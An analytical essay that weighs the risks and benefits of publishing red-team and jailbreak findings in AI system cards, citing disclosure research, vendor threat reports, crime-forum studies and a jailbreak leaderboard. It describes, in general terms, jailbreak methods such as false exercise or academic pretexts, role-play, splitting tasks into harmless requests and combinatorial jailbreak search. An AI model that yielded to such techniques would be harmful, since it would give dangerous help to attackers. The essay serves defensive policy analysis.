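Other evidence from the same year supports this. The security firm Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers that attackers used to control infected machines. Open-source or commercially available tools dominated the most common types, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

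These findings weaken the argument that capable attackers gain nothing from publication. State-sponsored groups can write their own tools, but some of them used free ones, presumably because it was cheaper. The map can't show how many attacks would not have happened without these tools. Litvak started with public tools and looked for their users, so he could not estimate the share of all attacks that relied on them. Defenders also use these tools. *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020), from the conference organiser Virus Bulletin, mentions that they are useful to newcomers and to defenders testing their own systems. Litvak used the borrowed code to build detection rules, since code that many attackers share is easier to recognise.

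### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues counted attacks on decoys, Ransbotham and Mitra counted alerts at protected companies, and Cyentia Institute mainly measured when exploitation happened. A policy could make attacks happen earlier without changing their number, as Mitra and Ransbotham found.

The studies also compare different kinds of publication. The decoy study compares published flaws with secret ones. The alert studies compare public posting with coordinated disclosure, which also ends in publication. The Cyentia reports are about exploit code, which is much more dangerous to release than a description. Exploit code could therefore help attackers even if public posting leaves the total number of attacks unchanged.

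None of the studies includes flaws that were never published. Researchers took their samples from public databases, so even the "secret" flaws in the decoy study were later published. The studies can compare earlier publication with later publication, but they can't show what would have happened if nobody had published the flaws.

### Whether finding flaws is worthwhile

Rescorla took up that missing comparison in 2004. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the company publishes a fix and attackers then exploit users who haven't installed it. Call the cost of those attacks *C*ₚᵤ. If the researcher stays silent, there may be no attacks. But with probability *p* an attacker finds the same flaw, exploits it privately at a cost of *C*ₚᵣ, and the public phase then follows anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces expected harm only if

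*p* × (*C*ₚᵣ + *C*ₚᵤ) > *C*ₚᵤ

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, *p* has to exceed 80%. Rescorla thought private exploitation was usually limited, because it involves fewer attackers and word of it tends to leak.

To estimate *p*, he used a public database of flaws to check whether researchers find fewer flaws as a program ages. They should if they are using up a limited supply, and two people would then have a reasonable chance of finding the same flaw. He found only weak evidence of a decline. On the most favourable reading, about half of the remaining flaws come to light every two and a half years, but he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case rediscovery would be very rare.

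Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, delaying their discovery has some value. With harm discounted at 3% a year, he calculated that discovery by an attacker would have to cause about 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher for reporting to be worthwhile. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of reporting, such as pressure on companies to write better software, and Rescorla warned that his data were poor. He also limited his conclusion to new examples of known types of flaw, and thought research into new types might well be worthwhile. Applied to system cards, this would favour reporting a new class of jailbreak over publishing another prompt from an old class.

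In a footnote, he added that the balance could change if a company could fix flaws without revealing them. He doubted that this was practical for software, because attackers reportedly examined patches to find out which flaws had been fixed.

### The 90-day rule in 2026

AI has undermined the assumption that rediscovery is rare. In April 2026, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people take goods from an online shop without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A member of the shop's staff told him that many nearly identical reports now arrive within days of someone finding a flaw with an AI tool. If *p* is close to 1, Rescorla's inequality favours reporting and fixing a flaw whenever attackers could do much damage by exploiting it privately.

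Anand argues, as The Decoder reported, that the 90-day rule depends on four assumptions that no longer hold: the finder is probably alone, anyone else who finds the flaw will take time over it, the company has a head start on attackers, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack. He tested the last assumption on React, a popular tool for building websites. He compared the code before and after a set of security patches and, with a language model's help, had a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take skilled people days.

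His most serious example is Dirty Frag, a flaw in Linux. Its finder had agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw.

Three cases chosen by a critic can't show how often the rule fails. They also don't support publishing everything immediately, since the damage from Dirty Frag came from publication before anyone had a patch. Anand instead recommends that companies repair critical flaws immediately and that researchers insist on shorter deadlines.

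His React experiment bears more on Project Zero's extra 30 days than on the original 90. Withholding the details after a patch comes out used to give users time to install it. If attackers can work out the details from the patch in half an hour, the delay mainly keeps information from defenders. The shop and Linux cases, by contrast, count against long private deadlines, because other people had already found the flaws.

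### How far the comparison holds for language models

Much of the harm from publishing a software flaw falls on people who update late. Cyentia Institute found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP products. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 8.4 million Windows computers, describes how a second installation or shared code can leave a computer vulnerable even after its owner installs a patch and believes the computer is protected.

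Hosted models largely avoid these delays. Attackers can probe a repaired model, but they have no patch to reverse-engineer. The developer can therefore fix flaws privately, which Rescorla doubted software companies could do.

Publishing a flaw is safer for a hosted model than for installed software, because the developer can fix the model for all users at once, but it is also less useful. A software company has to announce a flaw so that users know to install the patch. People who use Claude or GPT-6 Astra have nothing to install, so the announcement does little to protect them once the developer has fixed the flaw.

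The comparison with software is weakest on repair. The software studies all treat a flaw as either patched or unpatched, and a good patch closes it permanently. A developer that blocks a published jailbreak often stops only one version of it, and others of the same kind still work. In Mitra and Ransbotham's study, attackers appear to have moved on because countermeasures made their attacks useless. Jailbreakers have less reason to move on if a small change in wording makes the jailbreak work again. Full disclosure of software flaws made attacks start earlier, but this was offset because they also ended earlier, which may not happen with jailbreaks.

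Open-weight models are more like software that its maker never patches. In the decoy study, 77 of the 328 flaws had no patch, and attackers exploited 24% of these, compared with 14% of the whole sample. The numbers are small, and unpatched products may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that attackers don't lose interest just because a flaw is old. Software users can move to a newer product, but the person running a copy of an open-weight model may be the attacker, who doesn't want to replace it.

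System cards also contain different information from most software disclosures. The largest effects in the software studies involve exploit code. The closest equivalent for a language model is a working prompt, which system cards rarely include. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs tests gives the general method but not the requests, so it is closer to a short security notice. Browne's results suggest that such a description does limited harm until somebody supplies a tool for carrying out the attack. Refusal rates and capability scores have no counterpart in any of these studies, so the studies provide almost no evidence about the risk of publishing them.

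That evidence may still underestimate the danger of describing a method. In the decoy study, attackers needed an average of 40 days to turn a description without a patch into a first attack. A jailbreak is usually just text, so someone with an automated attacker like Owiredu-Ashley's may need only minutes.

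## Do attackers reuse published techniques?

Attackers have clearly used published exploit code against ordinary software, but the evidence about language models is weaker. Some comes from AI developers, who can read what banned users typed, and much of the rest from researchers who study crime forums. Both groups have seen people copy jailbreaks that were already public. There is no publicly documented case of an attack traced to a system card or safety report.

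Attackers can learn a technique from one another, from a research paper or from a developer's own report. Removing a method from a system card only stops attackers from learning it there, so evidence that they copy from forums or papers doesn't show that removing it would protect anyone.

### Google's reports on Gemini

The best early evidence is in Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which reviewed how state-backed hackers and propagandists had used Gemini. It found only a handful of jailbreak attempts, none of them original or persistent. The users relied on prompts that were already public, and the prompts failed. In one case, attackers tried several public prompts to get Gemini to write malicious code (Fortune, 2025). TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that the users included state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries, none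 of whom found a new technique.

These hackers reused published techniques, but to little effect. Google can also find and block any prompt that a hacker can find by searching the web. But Google reviewed only users it had identified as threats, so other people's jailbreaks may have worked and gone unnoticed.

By November, attackers were relying less on ready-made prompts. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers who gave innocent reasons for their requests, such as study or a training exercise. One group with apparent links to China asked Gemini for help breaking into a system, and Gemini refused. The group then presented the request as part of an exercise, got useful information, and kept using the same cover story for other tasks. An Iranian state-backed group also used false pretexts. Google named no published source for either group's method, and the first group seems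 to have found its method by trial and error.

In such cases, someone could easily mistake resemblance for copying. The Iranian group was using academic framing before Owiredu-Ashley's 2026 study of automated jailbreaks listed it among its strategies. If Google had caught the group a year later, an investigator might have concluded that the group had learned the method from him. However, he took the strategy from earlier papers that the group could also have read.

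In February 2026, Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced state-backed groups, but had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models by querying them. The statement therefore seems to be about attacks on the models themselves, and doesn't rule out jailbreaks by people seeking harmful help.

Three months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert, a technique it called simple. It also described attackers experimenting with a more ambitious use of published material, an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool that drew on more than 85,000 reports of software flaws. WooYun, a Chinese platform, had collected the reports from researchers between 2010 and 2016. The add-on was meant to help a model recognise similar flaws in new code. Another group sent thousands of repetitive prompts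 to analyse publicly listed flaws and test exploit code for them.

Researchers submitted the WooYun reports to get flaws fixed, but attackers found a new use for them at least a decade after the oldest were written. Google didn't report that the add-on had led to a successful attack. Still, if models make it easier to turn a description of a method into an attack, even a general description could help an attacker more today than it would have in 2023.

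### Anthropic's case studies

Anthropic's most recent evidence is in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of typical misuse.

In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-backed group used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to a lone political activist.

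Anthropic doesn't say that other attackers learned the approach from its November report, though they might have. It points to free software such as PentAGI, which coordinates AI agents through the stages of a break-in. At least two of the groups used software of this kind, while others built their own. Better models may also have made an obvious idea practical for many people at once. Showing that the November report was responsible would require more specific evidence, such as attackers copying a detail that appeared only there, and Anthropic reports none.

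In another case, an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters appeared to collect reports submitted to bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. The affiliate used the reports to study particular targets, and also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they broke into. Bug reports serve a similar purpose to red-team findings, so this is evidence that at least one criminal considered such material worth reading. But a bug report usually concerns one company's systems, so it is more useful than a system card for planning a specific break-in.

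None of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used AI for much of the work, but their methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched devices. This suggests most of them had little need for new methods from a red-team report. However, only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Claude Fable or Mythos, whose extra safeguards would make a published method more valuable.

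### Jailbreaks on crime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines 97,895 crime forum threads that contain AI-related terms and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two of the researchers analysed more than 3,200 threads by hand, and one read over 20,000 further discussions.

Forum members had some early success jailbreaking commercial chatbots. After late 2024 they became frustrated, because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a week or a few days. They turned to sharing well-known jailbreaks for open-weight models that they could run offline, although they found these models slower and much less useful.

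Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards work, at least against beginners. But the lifetimes are forum members' impressions. Jailbreaks on open forums may also fail sooner than others, because Google and other companies monitor these forums and can try to block the jailbreaks they find. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private might be able to use it for much longer.

Some public jailbreaks keep working after a model is replaced. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked on its successor.

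The usefulness of a published jailbreak also depends on the model. FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied more than a hundredfold.

Much of the forum interest in jailbroken tools came from people asking for free access. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these tools to learn hacking or write working programs. More experienced members mainly used ordinary chatbots for routine coding, which often doesn't require a jailbreak.

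Sellers have also turned jailbreaks into products. People claiming to have developed one criminal chatbot admitted that users could get results at least as good from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lin and others of 212 services that sold access to jailbroken models, all of which ran on eight underlying services. A seller could copy a jailbreak from a research paper and sell access to it to hundreds of customers who had never heard of the paper.

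Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, examined fewer conversations but included forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They searched a security company's archive for January to July 2025, found 12,707 threads, and kept the 163 that were relevant. These threads came from 21 forums and included posts by 1,661 people. They rated about a third of the threads as technically advanced.

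Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the recorded topics. Most of these conversations contained either general principles, such as role-play, or detailed, ready-to-use prompts. Members also compared models, and often described Claude as harder to jailbreak and DeepSeek as easier. As in the larger study, members dismissed several criminal chatbots as repackaged jailbreaks.

The case for graded disclosure depends on attackers copying exact prompts much more than general descriptions. Dupont and colleagues found forum members sharing both, but they give one combined figure and didn't test whether either worked. Their study confirms that ready-made prompts circulate among criminals without showing that general descriptions are harmless.

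### How a few prompts come to dominate

If attackers mostly copy each other, a few successful prompts should account for a large share of attempts. Data from *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) appear to show this. The researchers used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak prompts and voted on them, and which listed the most popular prompts at the top. From 188 copies saved between February and December 2023, they recovered 76 prompts that fitted their criteria. In their daily samples, one prompt after another became popular and crowded out the others.

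These samples don't record what attackers did. Piet and colleagues simulated ten choices a day, using one of two rules for each, with equal probability. Under the rule for novices, the chance of choosing prompt *i* was its share of the positive net votes:

*P*(*i*) = *v*ᵢ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₘ)

Simulated novices chose prompts in proportion to their votes. If three prompts had 600, 300 and 100 votes, novices would choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The rule for experienced users was similar but used how fast each prompt was gaining votes. Both rules assume that attackers follow the website's voters, many of whom may have been hobbyists. The simulation shows how a public ranking could concentrate attacks on a few prompts, but it doesn't show that this happened.

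The researchers also trained a jailbreak detector on only the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This suggests that most new jailbreaks resembled old ones, as they would if people were copying and adapting them. But 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in the data were repeated draws from the same 76 prompts, which makes the later ones look more familiar than they might have been in real use. Only 54 came from a log of real chatbot conversations.

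### Research papers

The clearest link between research and crime forums is a single post from 9 July 2025, in which a member of XSS, one of the more exclusive forums, shared a link to a jailbreak paper released the month before. Dupont and colleagues mention other posts in which members shared academic papers and considered whether the methods would be useful for crime. So at least some forum members follow the research closely, although the July post doesn't show that anyone used the method.

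Hughes and colleagues argue that new kinds of attack rarely come from the criminal underground, which has little money or expertise for research. They say criminals mostly adapt what academics, security companies and governments have developed.

They also say criminals ignore much of that research because a method that works for experts in a well-funded laboratory may be too complicated or expensive for someone who can buy a ready-made script. They found no notable discussion of complex ways of manipulating models in the threads they read.

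By this reasoning, criminals are most likely to adopt methods that need few resources and are easy to explain, including some that a system card can describe in one sentence. In the Trajectory Labs tests that Anthropic describes, testers divided a task into harmless-looking requests. That method is easier for an attacker to reuse than one from a paper full of mathematics, and also easier to think of without help.

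### Developers' own reports

The forum studies contain one sign that criminals notice what AI developers publish about testing. In May 2025, a member of the forum Exploit.in offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. Another member replied that Claude was hard to jailbreak, citing its developers' recent offer of $15,000 to $20,000 for a jailbreak. This person had evidently heard about a public reward for testers.

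Bostrom warned that publicity can draw attackers to a weakness, but here the news seems to have suggested that an attack would be difficult. We can't tell from one remark how often this happens. The member may also have learned about the reward from a news story, and a reward offer contains no finding that an attacker could reuse.

Neither forum study set out to look for uses of system cards. Hughes and colleagues studied whether criminals had adopted AI, and Dupont and colleagues studied what criminals thought of AI and which tools they could get. Their data end in December and July 2025, respectively, before Anthropic and OpenAI published the detailed cards of September 2026.

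### Why a missing trace is weak evidence

The lack of a documented case would count for more if investigators were likely to recognise one. Suppose a fraction *r* of attacks rely on something in a system card, and investigators would identify the source in a fraction *d* of those attacks. If they examine *n* independent attacks, the chance that they find no trace at all is

(1 − *rd*)ⁿ

Suppose that one attack in ten relies on a system card and that investigators examine 100 attacks. If they recognise the source half the time, they have less than a 1% chance of identifying none of these attacks. If they recognise it only 2% of the time, that chance rises to about 82%, so finding no cases would be weak evidence that attackers don't regularly use system cards.

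The real value of *d* is probably low. Litvak could trace public hacking tools because pieces of their code remained in the malicious programs. An idea from a system card can't be traced this way once a reader has reworded it. A developer can see the request a user typed, but usually not what the user read beforehand. If an attacker uses a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer doesn't see the request either.

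AI developers have the most information about misuse, but they also have little incentive to check whether their own reports have helped attackers, because a positive finding would embarrass them.

Researchers who study forums have a different problem, because skilled attackers may never post. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and acknowledge that closed groups and larger criminal organisations may behave differently. Dupont and colleagues had access to more exclusive forums, but they warn that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Some posts may also come from undercover security analysts, who have to join in to keep their access. The person who shared the jailbreak paper could have been one of them.

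Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI tools were giving criminals a large advantage, somebody would probably be selling guides or services based on it. This argument is reasonable for mass-market crime, where people make money by selling tools, but much weaker for spies and closed criminal groups, who gain more by keeping a working method secret.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and attribute research to criminals. In August 2025, the security company ESET discovered PROMPTLOCK, a program that used a language model to generate ransomware code, and the discovery alarmed the security industry. The program was a prototype built by academics at New York University, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. Google still included it in its November list of AI-enabled malware, labelled as a proof of concept.

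### Testing where a technique came from

An easy first step would be to search all 97,895 forum threads for the titles and web addresses of system cards, since academics can apply for access to the archive that Hughes and colleagues used. This would show whether forum members share the documents, and the surrounding posts might show what they hope to learn. The search wouldn't detect people who read the cards without mentioning them.

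Exact prompts are easier to trace than general ideas. When a developer publishes a jailbreak that no longer works, it could add an unusual phrase that doesn't affect the attack. If that phrase later appeared in users' requests, it would be strong evidence of copying. The developer still couldn't tell whether those users had read the system card or found the prompt reposted on a forum.

For general methods, a developer would have to compare the number of attempts before and after publication. But system cards usually come out on the same day as the models they describe. Many people test a new model in its first week, so attempts would probably rise even if nobody read the card.

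A randomised trial would deal with this problem. A developer could start with 30 repaired weaknesses of similar severity, after checking that the methods for exploiting them don't work on other companies' models or on open-weight ones. It would randomly choose ten to describe in general terms, ten to publish with the exact prompts, and ten to leave out, then count the attempts to use each method over the next three months. The people classifying the attempts shouldn't know which methods the developer has published.

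If attempts averaged 20 for each method the card omitted, 22 for each it described generally and 60 for each it published as an exact prompt, the result would support graded disclosure. If the methods described generally also averaged about 60, the result would support withholding general descriptions too. An average of about 20 in all three groups would suggest that attackers weren't using the card. With only ten methods in each group, one unusually popular jailbreak could distort an average, so the developer would need to repeat the trial with several models.

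Even a clear result would measure copying rather than harm, because the developer would have fixed the weaknesses before the trial began. Researchers could learn more about successful attacks by interviewing offenders, as Hughes and colleagues recommend, or by examining devices the police have seized. A browsing history might show that an attacker opened a system card shortly before trying a method it describes. Such evidence would come only from people who had been caught, and skilled attackers are probably caught less often.

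## Do defenders use the published detail?

Defenders use published attacks, but most of the evidence concerns research papers and public jailbreaks, not system cards. Independent testers build new tests from this material, and AI developers can train safeguards on it. There is much less evidence that a regulator, or a company building on a model, has acted differently because of a detail in a system card.

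### Who could use a report

| Defender | What it could do with a report | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Repair the model | Its own findings, which it already has |
| Rival developers | Look for the same weakness and train safeguards against it | Attack classes, and ideally exact prompts |
| Companies that build on the model | Choose between models and add their own filters | Refusal rates and known gaps, with the test conditions |
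| Independent testers | Check the developer's claims and design harder tests | Test conditions and attack classes |
| Regulators | Judge whether a developer is careless | Comparable results and the evidence behind them |

The developer gains least from publication. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its detectors to catch the most dangerous users. It could have done this without publishing anything. A developer can also leave a weakness it finds unfixed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, warn that red-teaming becomes "performative" unless the company ranks the problems it finds, fixes them and checks the fixes. Publication could reveal that a company isn't fixing its problems, if the same weakness appears in one system card after another.

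For companies that build on models, the evidence is mostly advice. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends that organisations publish the success rate of each family of attacks with every model release, and hold back a new version if it does worse against the most important families. Cisco sells AI security products, and its recommendation doesn't show that customers work this way. The cloud company Ubicloud did use published attacks, comparing Claude with open-weight models on archived prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. None of the prompts worked on three of the four models. Ubicloud warned that a buyer who relied on such familiar tests would think the best open-weight models were about as safe as Claude. Customers can easily reuse exact prompts, but old ones show little about how well a model will resist new attacks.

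Regulators seem to act on other information. US officials restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a jailbreak that researchers found after the model's release, so its system card could not have described it. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of systematically copying the abilities of American models. Anthropic published its latest evidence of the practice a few days later, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The agencies may have drawn on Anthropic's public disclosure in February, or on what the company shared with the authorities privately.

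### Training safeguards on published attacks

Rival developers have the most to gain from exact prompts. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six published attack methods. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per method, which they used to train a filter that screens users' requests. They tested the filter with GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

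The filter cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions it had not seen. If 500 out of 1,000 attacks had worked before, about two would work afterwards if they were of the same kind, or 32 if they were altered. When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations. The number of harmless requests the filter blocked barely rose.

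This is good evidence that one published prompt can help a defender a great deal. It doesn't show that the prompt has to be public, because a developer could train the same filter on an example it received privately. An attacker could also use a language model to produce variations on a published prompt. A general description might even be enough for defenders, since the model that wrote the imitations began by summarising the strategy behind each example, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

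Peng and colleagues also chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas real attackers could study the new filter and look for a way round it. The method depends on noticing a jailbreak before it does much damage, so they thought it might be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause great harm. The case for withholding prompts is also strongest in those situations.

By 2026 the best-protected models used layered defences rather than a single filter. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of models, attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on such defences. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Timm and colleagues expected exact public prompts to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate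 widely. They didn't measure this, but Ubicloud's results are consistent with it. If Timm and colleagues are right, developers act on published prompts, although they may also find the same prompts in their own users' requests.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Davies reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every frontier model it tested despite layered defences, but that doing so had become significantly harder. The team works directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, so those companies don't have to wait for a publication to learn what it finds.

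### Defences that two developers had not adopted

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, is the clearest case of defenders using published attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They usually took the idea behind a published attack and wrote a new version. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

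Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
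| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The zeros also don't show that no combination works. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work (at 95% confidence), which would be about 300,000 out of 100 million. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be particularly effective against well-protected models.

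The expert's choices succeeded far more often than the random ones, 77% of the time against 6% for Grok 4.5. Knowing which public techniques tend to work therefore helped a lot. A system card that ranks attack classes by success rate gives some of that knowledge both to attackers and to testers who want to find a model's weaknesses before attackers do.

Alongside the results, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards. A developer can meet it using only defences that other developers have publicly described and already use in their products. These include filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity. Timm and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent as evidence of layered defences in use. Here, outside defenders used a system card for its account of the safeguards, not for its attack findings.

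If the defences were public, the developers of Grok and Gemini may have lacked the will to adopt them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* takes this view and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". A comparison of two Grok models gives this view some support. The jailbreaks the expert chose included ten universal ones for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The newer model did no better in the other four fields. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, may have been able to strengthen its safeguards where it made the effort.

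But knowing that a filter exists isn't enough to build a good one. A developer also has to gather training examples and decide how many harmless requests to block. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that monitors of internal activity need calibration and validation, and the strongest developers took more than a year to reach their present level. The leaderboard doesn't show whether a company didn't try or started late. A shortage of published attacks doesn't explain the result in either case, since the attacks came mostly from public sources. More detailed red-team findings in other companies' system cards would probably have made little difference.

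A public ranking might do more, by embarrassing the companies at the bottom. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model, so later results may show whether Grok and Gemini improve. They won't show the cause of any improvement, which could be the embarrassment, details in the unredacted report that FAR.AI gave the companies before publication, or work that was already under way.

### What three model reports left out

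Independent testers can only use detail that developers publish. Reed and colleagues checked three spring 2025 reports against the STREAM standard. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none described a single test completely, and only eight of the 23 criteria were fully met for any test in any of them. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 relevant criteria at least in part, and Google's met five of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another.

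The detail that OpenAI did publish was useful. Its report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, and stated that the test used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI had disclosed its format, Reed and colleagues could suggest why OpenAI's test had missed this difference.

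Publishing much of the missing information would have posed no obvious danger. The human experts' scores that Google omitted were already available in published research. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the other three, though one of these comparisons favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Without those scores, a reader of Google's report would not have known that the model performed at about expert level. The margins of error missing from the other two reports would not have helped an attacker either.

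None of the three reports stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's danger. Publishing that information carries little risk, although a developer may not want to commit itself in advance.

The danger of publishing is a better explanation for two other gaps, the lack of sample questions and the lack of full accounts of how testers got the best performance from a model. But OpenAI had already published a partly redacted question in an earlier study, and developers may also have wanted to keep their testing methods from competitors.

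The comparison by Reed and colleagues covers only benchmark tests, so it doesn't show what developers leave out of their red-teaming sections. It is also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed. But concern about helping attackers can't explain most of the omissions in these three reports.

### The dispute over the espionage report

In November 2025, defenders publicly complained that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lacked detail. The report described how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic said it published the case partly to help others strengthen their defences.

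The report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that an organisation can look for in its own records. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that defenders could not act on anything in the report, and that security products already detect the standard techniques it described. Another critic, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, said such a report would normally list web domains, file fingerprints and the tools used. Anthropic mentioned widely available hacking tools but didn't name any. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included indicators in its report on a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

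Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. He told CyberScoop that the indicators were "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Anthropic also notified authorities and affected organisations. Potential victims that had neither an agreement nor a warning had no indicators to check.

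In the reply CyberScoop quoted, Klein didn't explain what harm publication would have done. Publishing indicators shows attackers which of their servers investigators have found, but it doesn't teach anyone else how to attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, made a riskier request when she said defenders would learn more from specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures. A prompt that got Claude to take part in a break-in could help other attackers until Anthropic blocked it, while a list of the model's failures would be much safer to publish. Anthropic could have fully addressed Beaumont's complaint and partly met Easterly's request without publishing a working prompt.

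Ten months later, Anthropic did publish indicators for several of the operations in its September 2026 report on misuse, including internet addresses, web domains and the names of fraudulent apps. The report also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic says it publishes such cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, so it is unclear whether the critics influenced the change.

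The same report suggests that indicators are becoming less useful against the most capable groups. One Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild any detected malware until it went unnoticed. A published file fingerprint might therefore be out of date within days. It could still help an organisation discover an earlier break-in by the group, because new versions of the malware don't change the victim's old records.

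Security analysts at least keep track of these reports. Malpedia, a reference library on malicious software, lists Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports and indexes them by the groups they describe. This shows that analysts thought the reports were worth filing, but not that the reports stopped any attacks.

### Whether private channels would do as well

Developers could share some kinds of detail privately instead of publishing them. Rival developers can train a filter on a jailbreak prompt without the prompt being public, as long as the private channel reaches the people who need it. Private sharing works less well for indicators of compromise, because almost any organisation could be a victim. It also defeats the purpose of reporting test conditions and error margins, which is to let outsiders compare models.

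Existing channels for reporting AI flaws often don't get the details to other defenders who could use them. *FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 such channels, run by developers, security agencies and others. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. The reporting forms require between four and about 20 answers, and only three of the 12 channels accepted anonymous reports.

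The FLARE-AI system would let a person fill in one form and send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. It is voluntary, and its designers haven't yet measured whether it speeds up repairs. They acknowledge that it may favour large organisations, which can afford to connect their own systems to it. The recipients they describe don't include companies that build on a model. The system also mainly carries reports from outsiders to developers, whereas a system card tells outsiders what the developer found. It would not replace a red-team section unless developers used it to warn one another.

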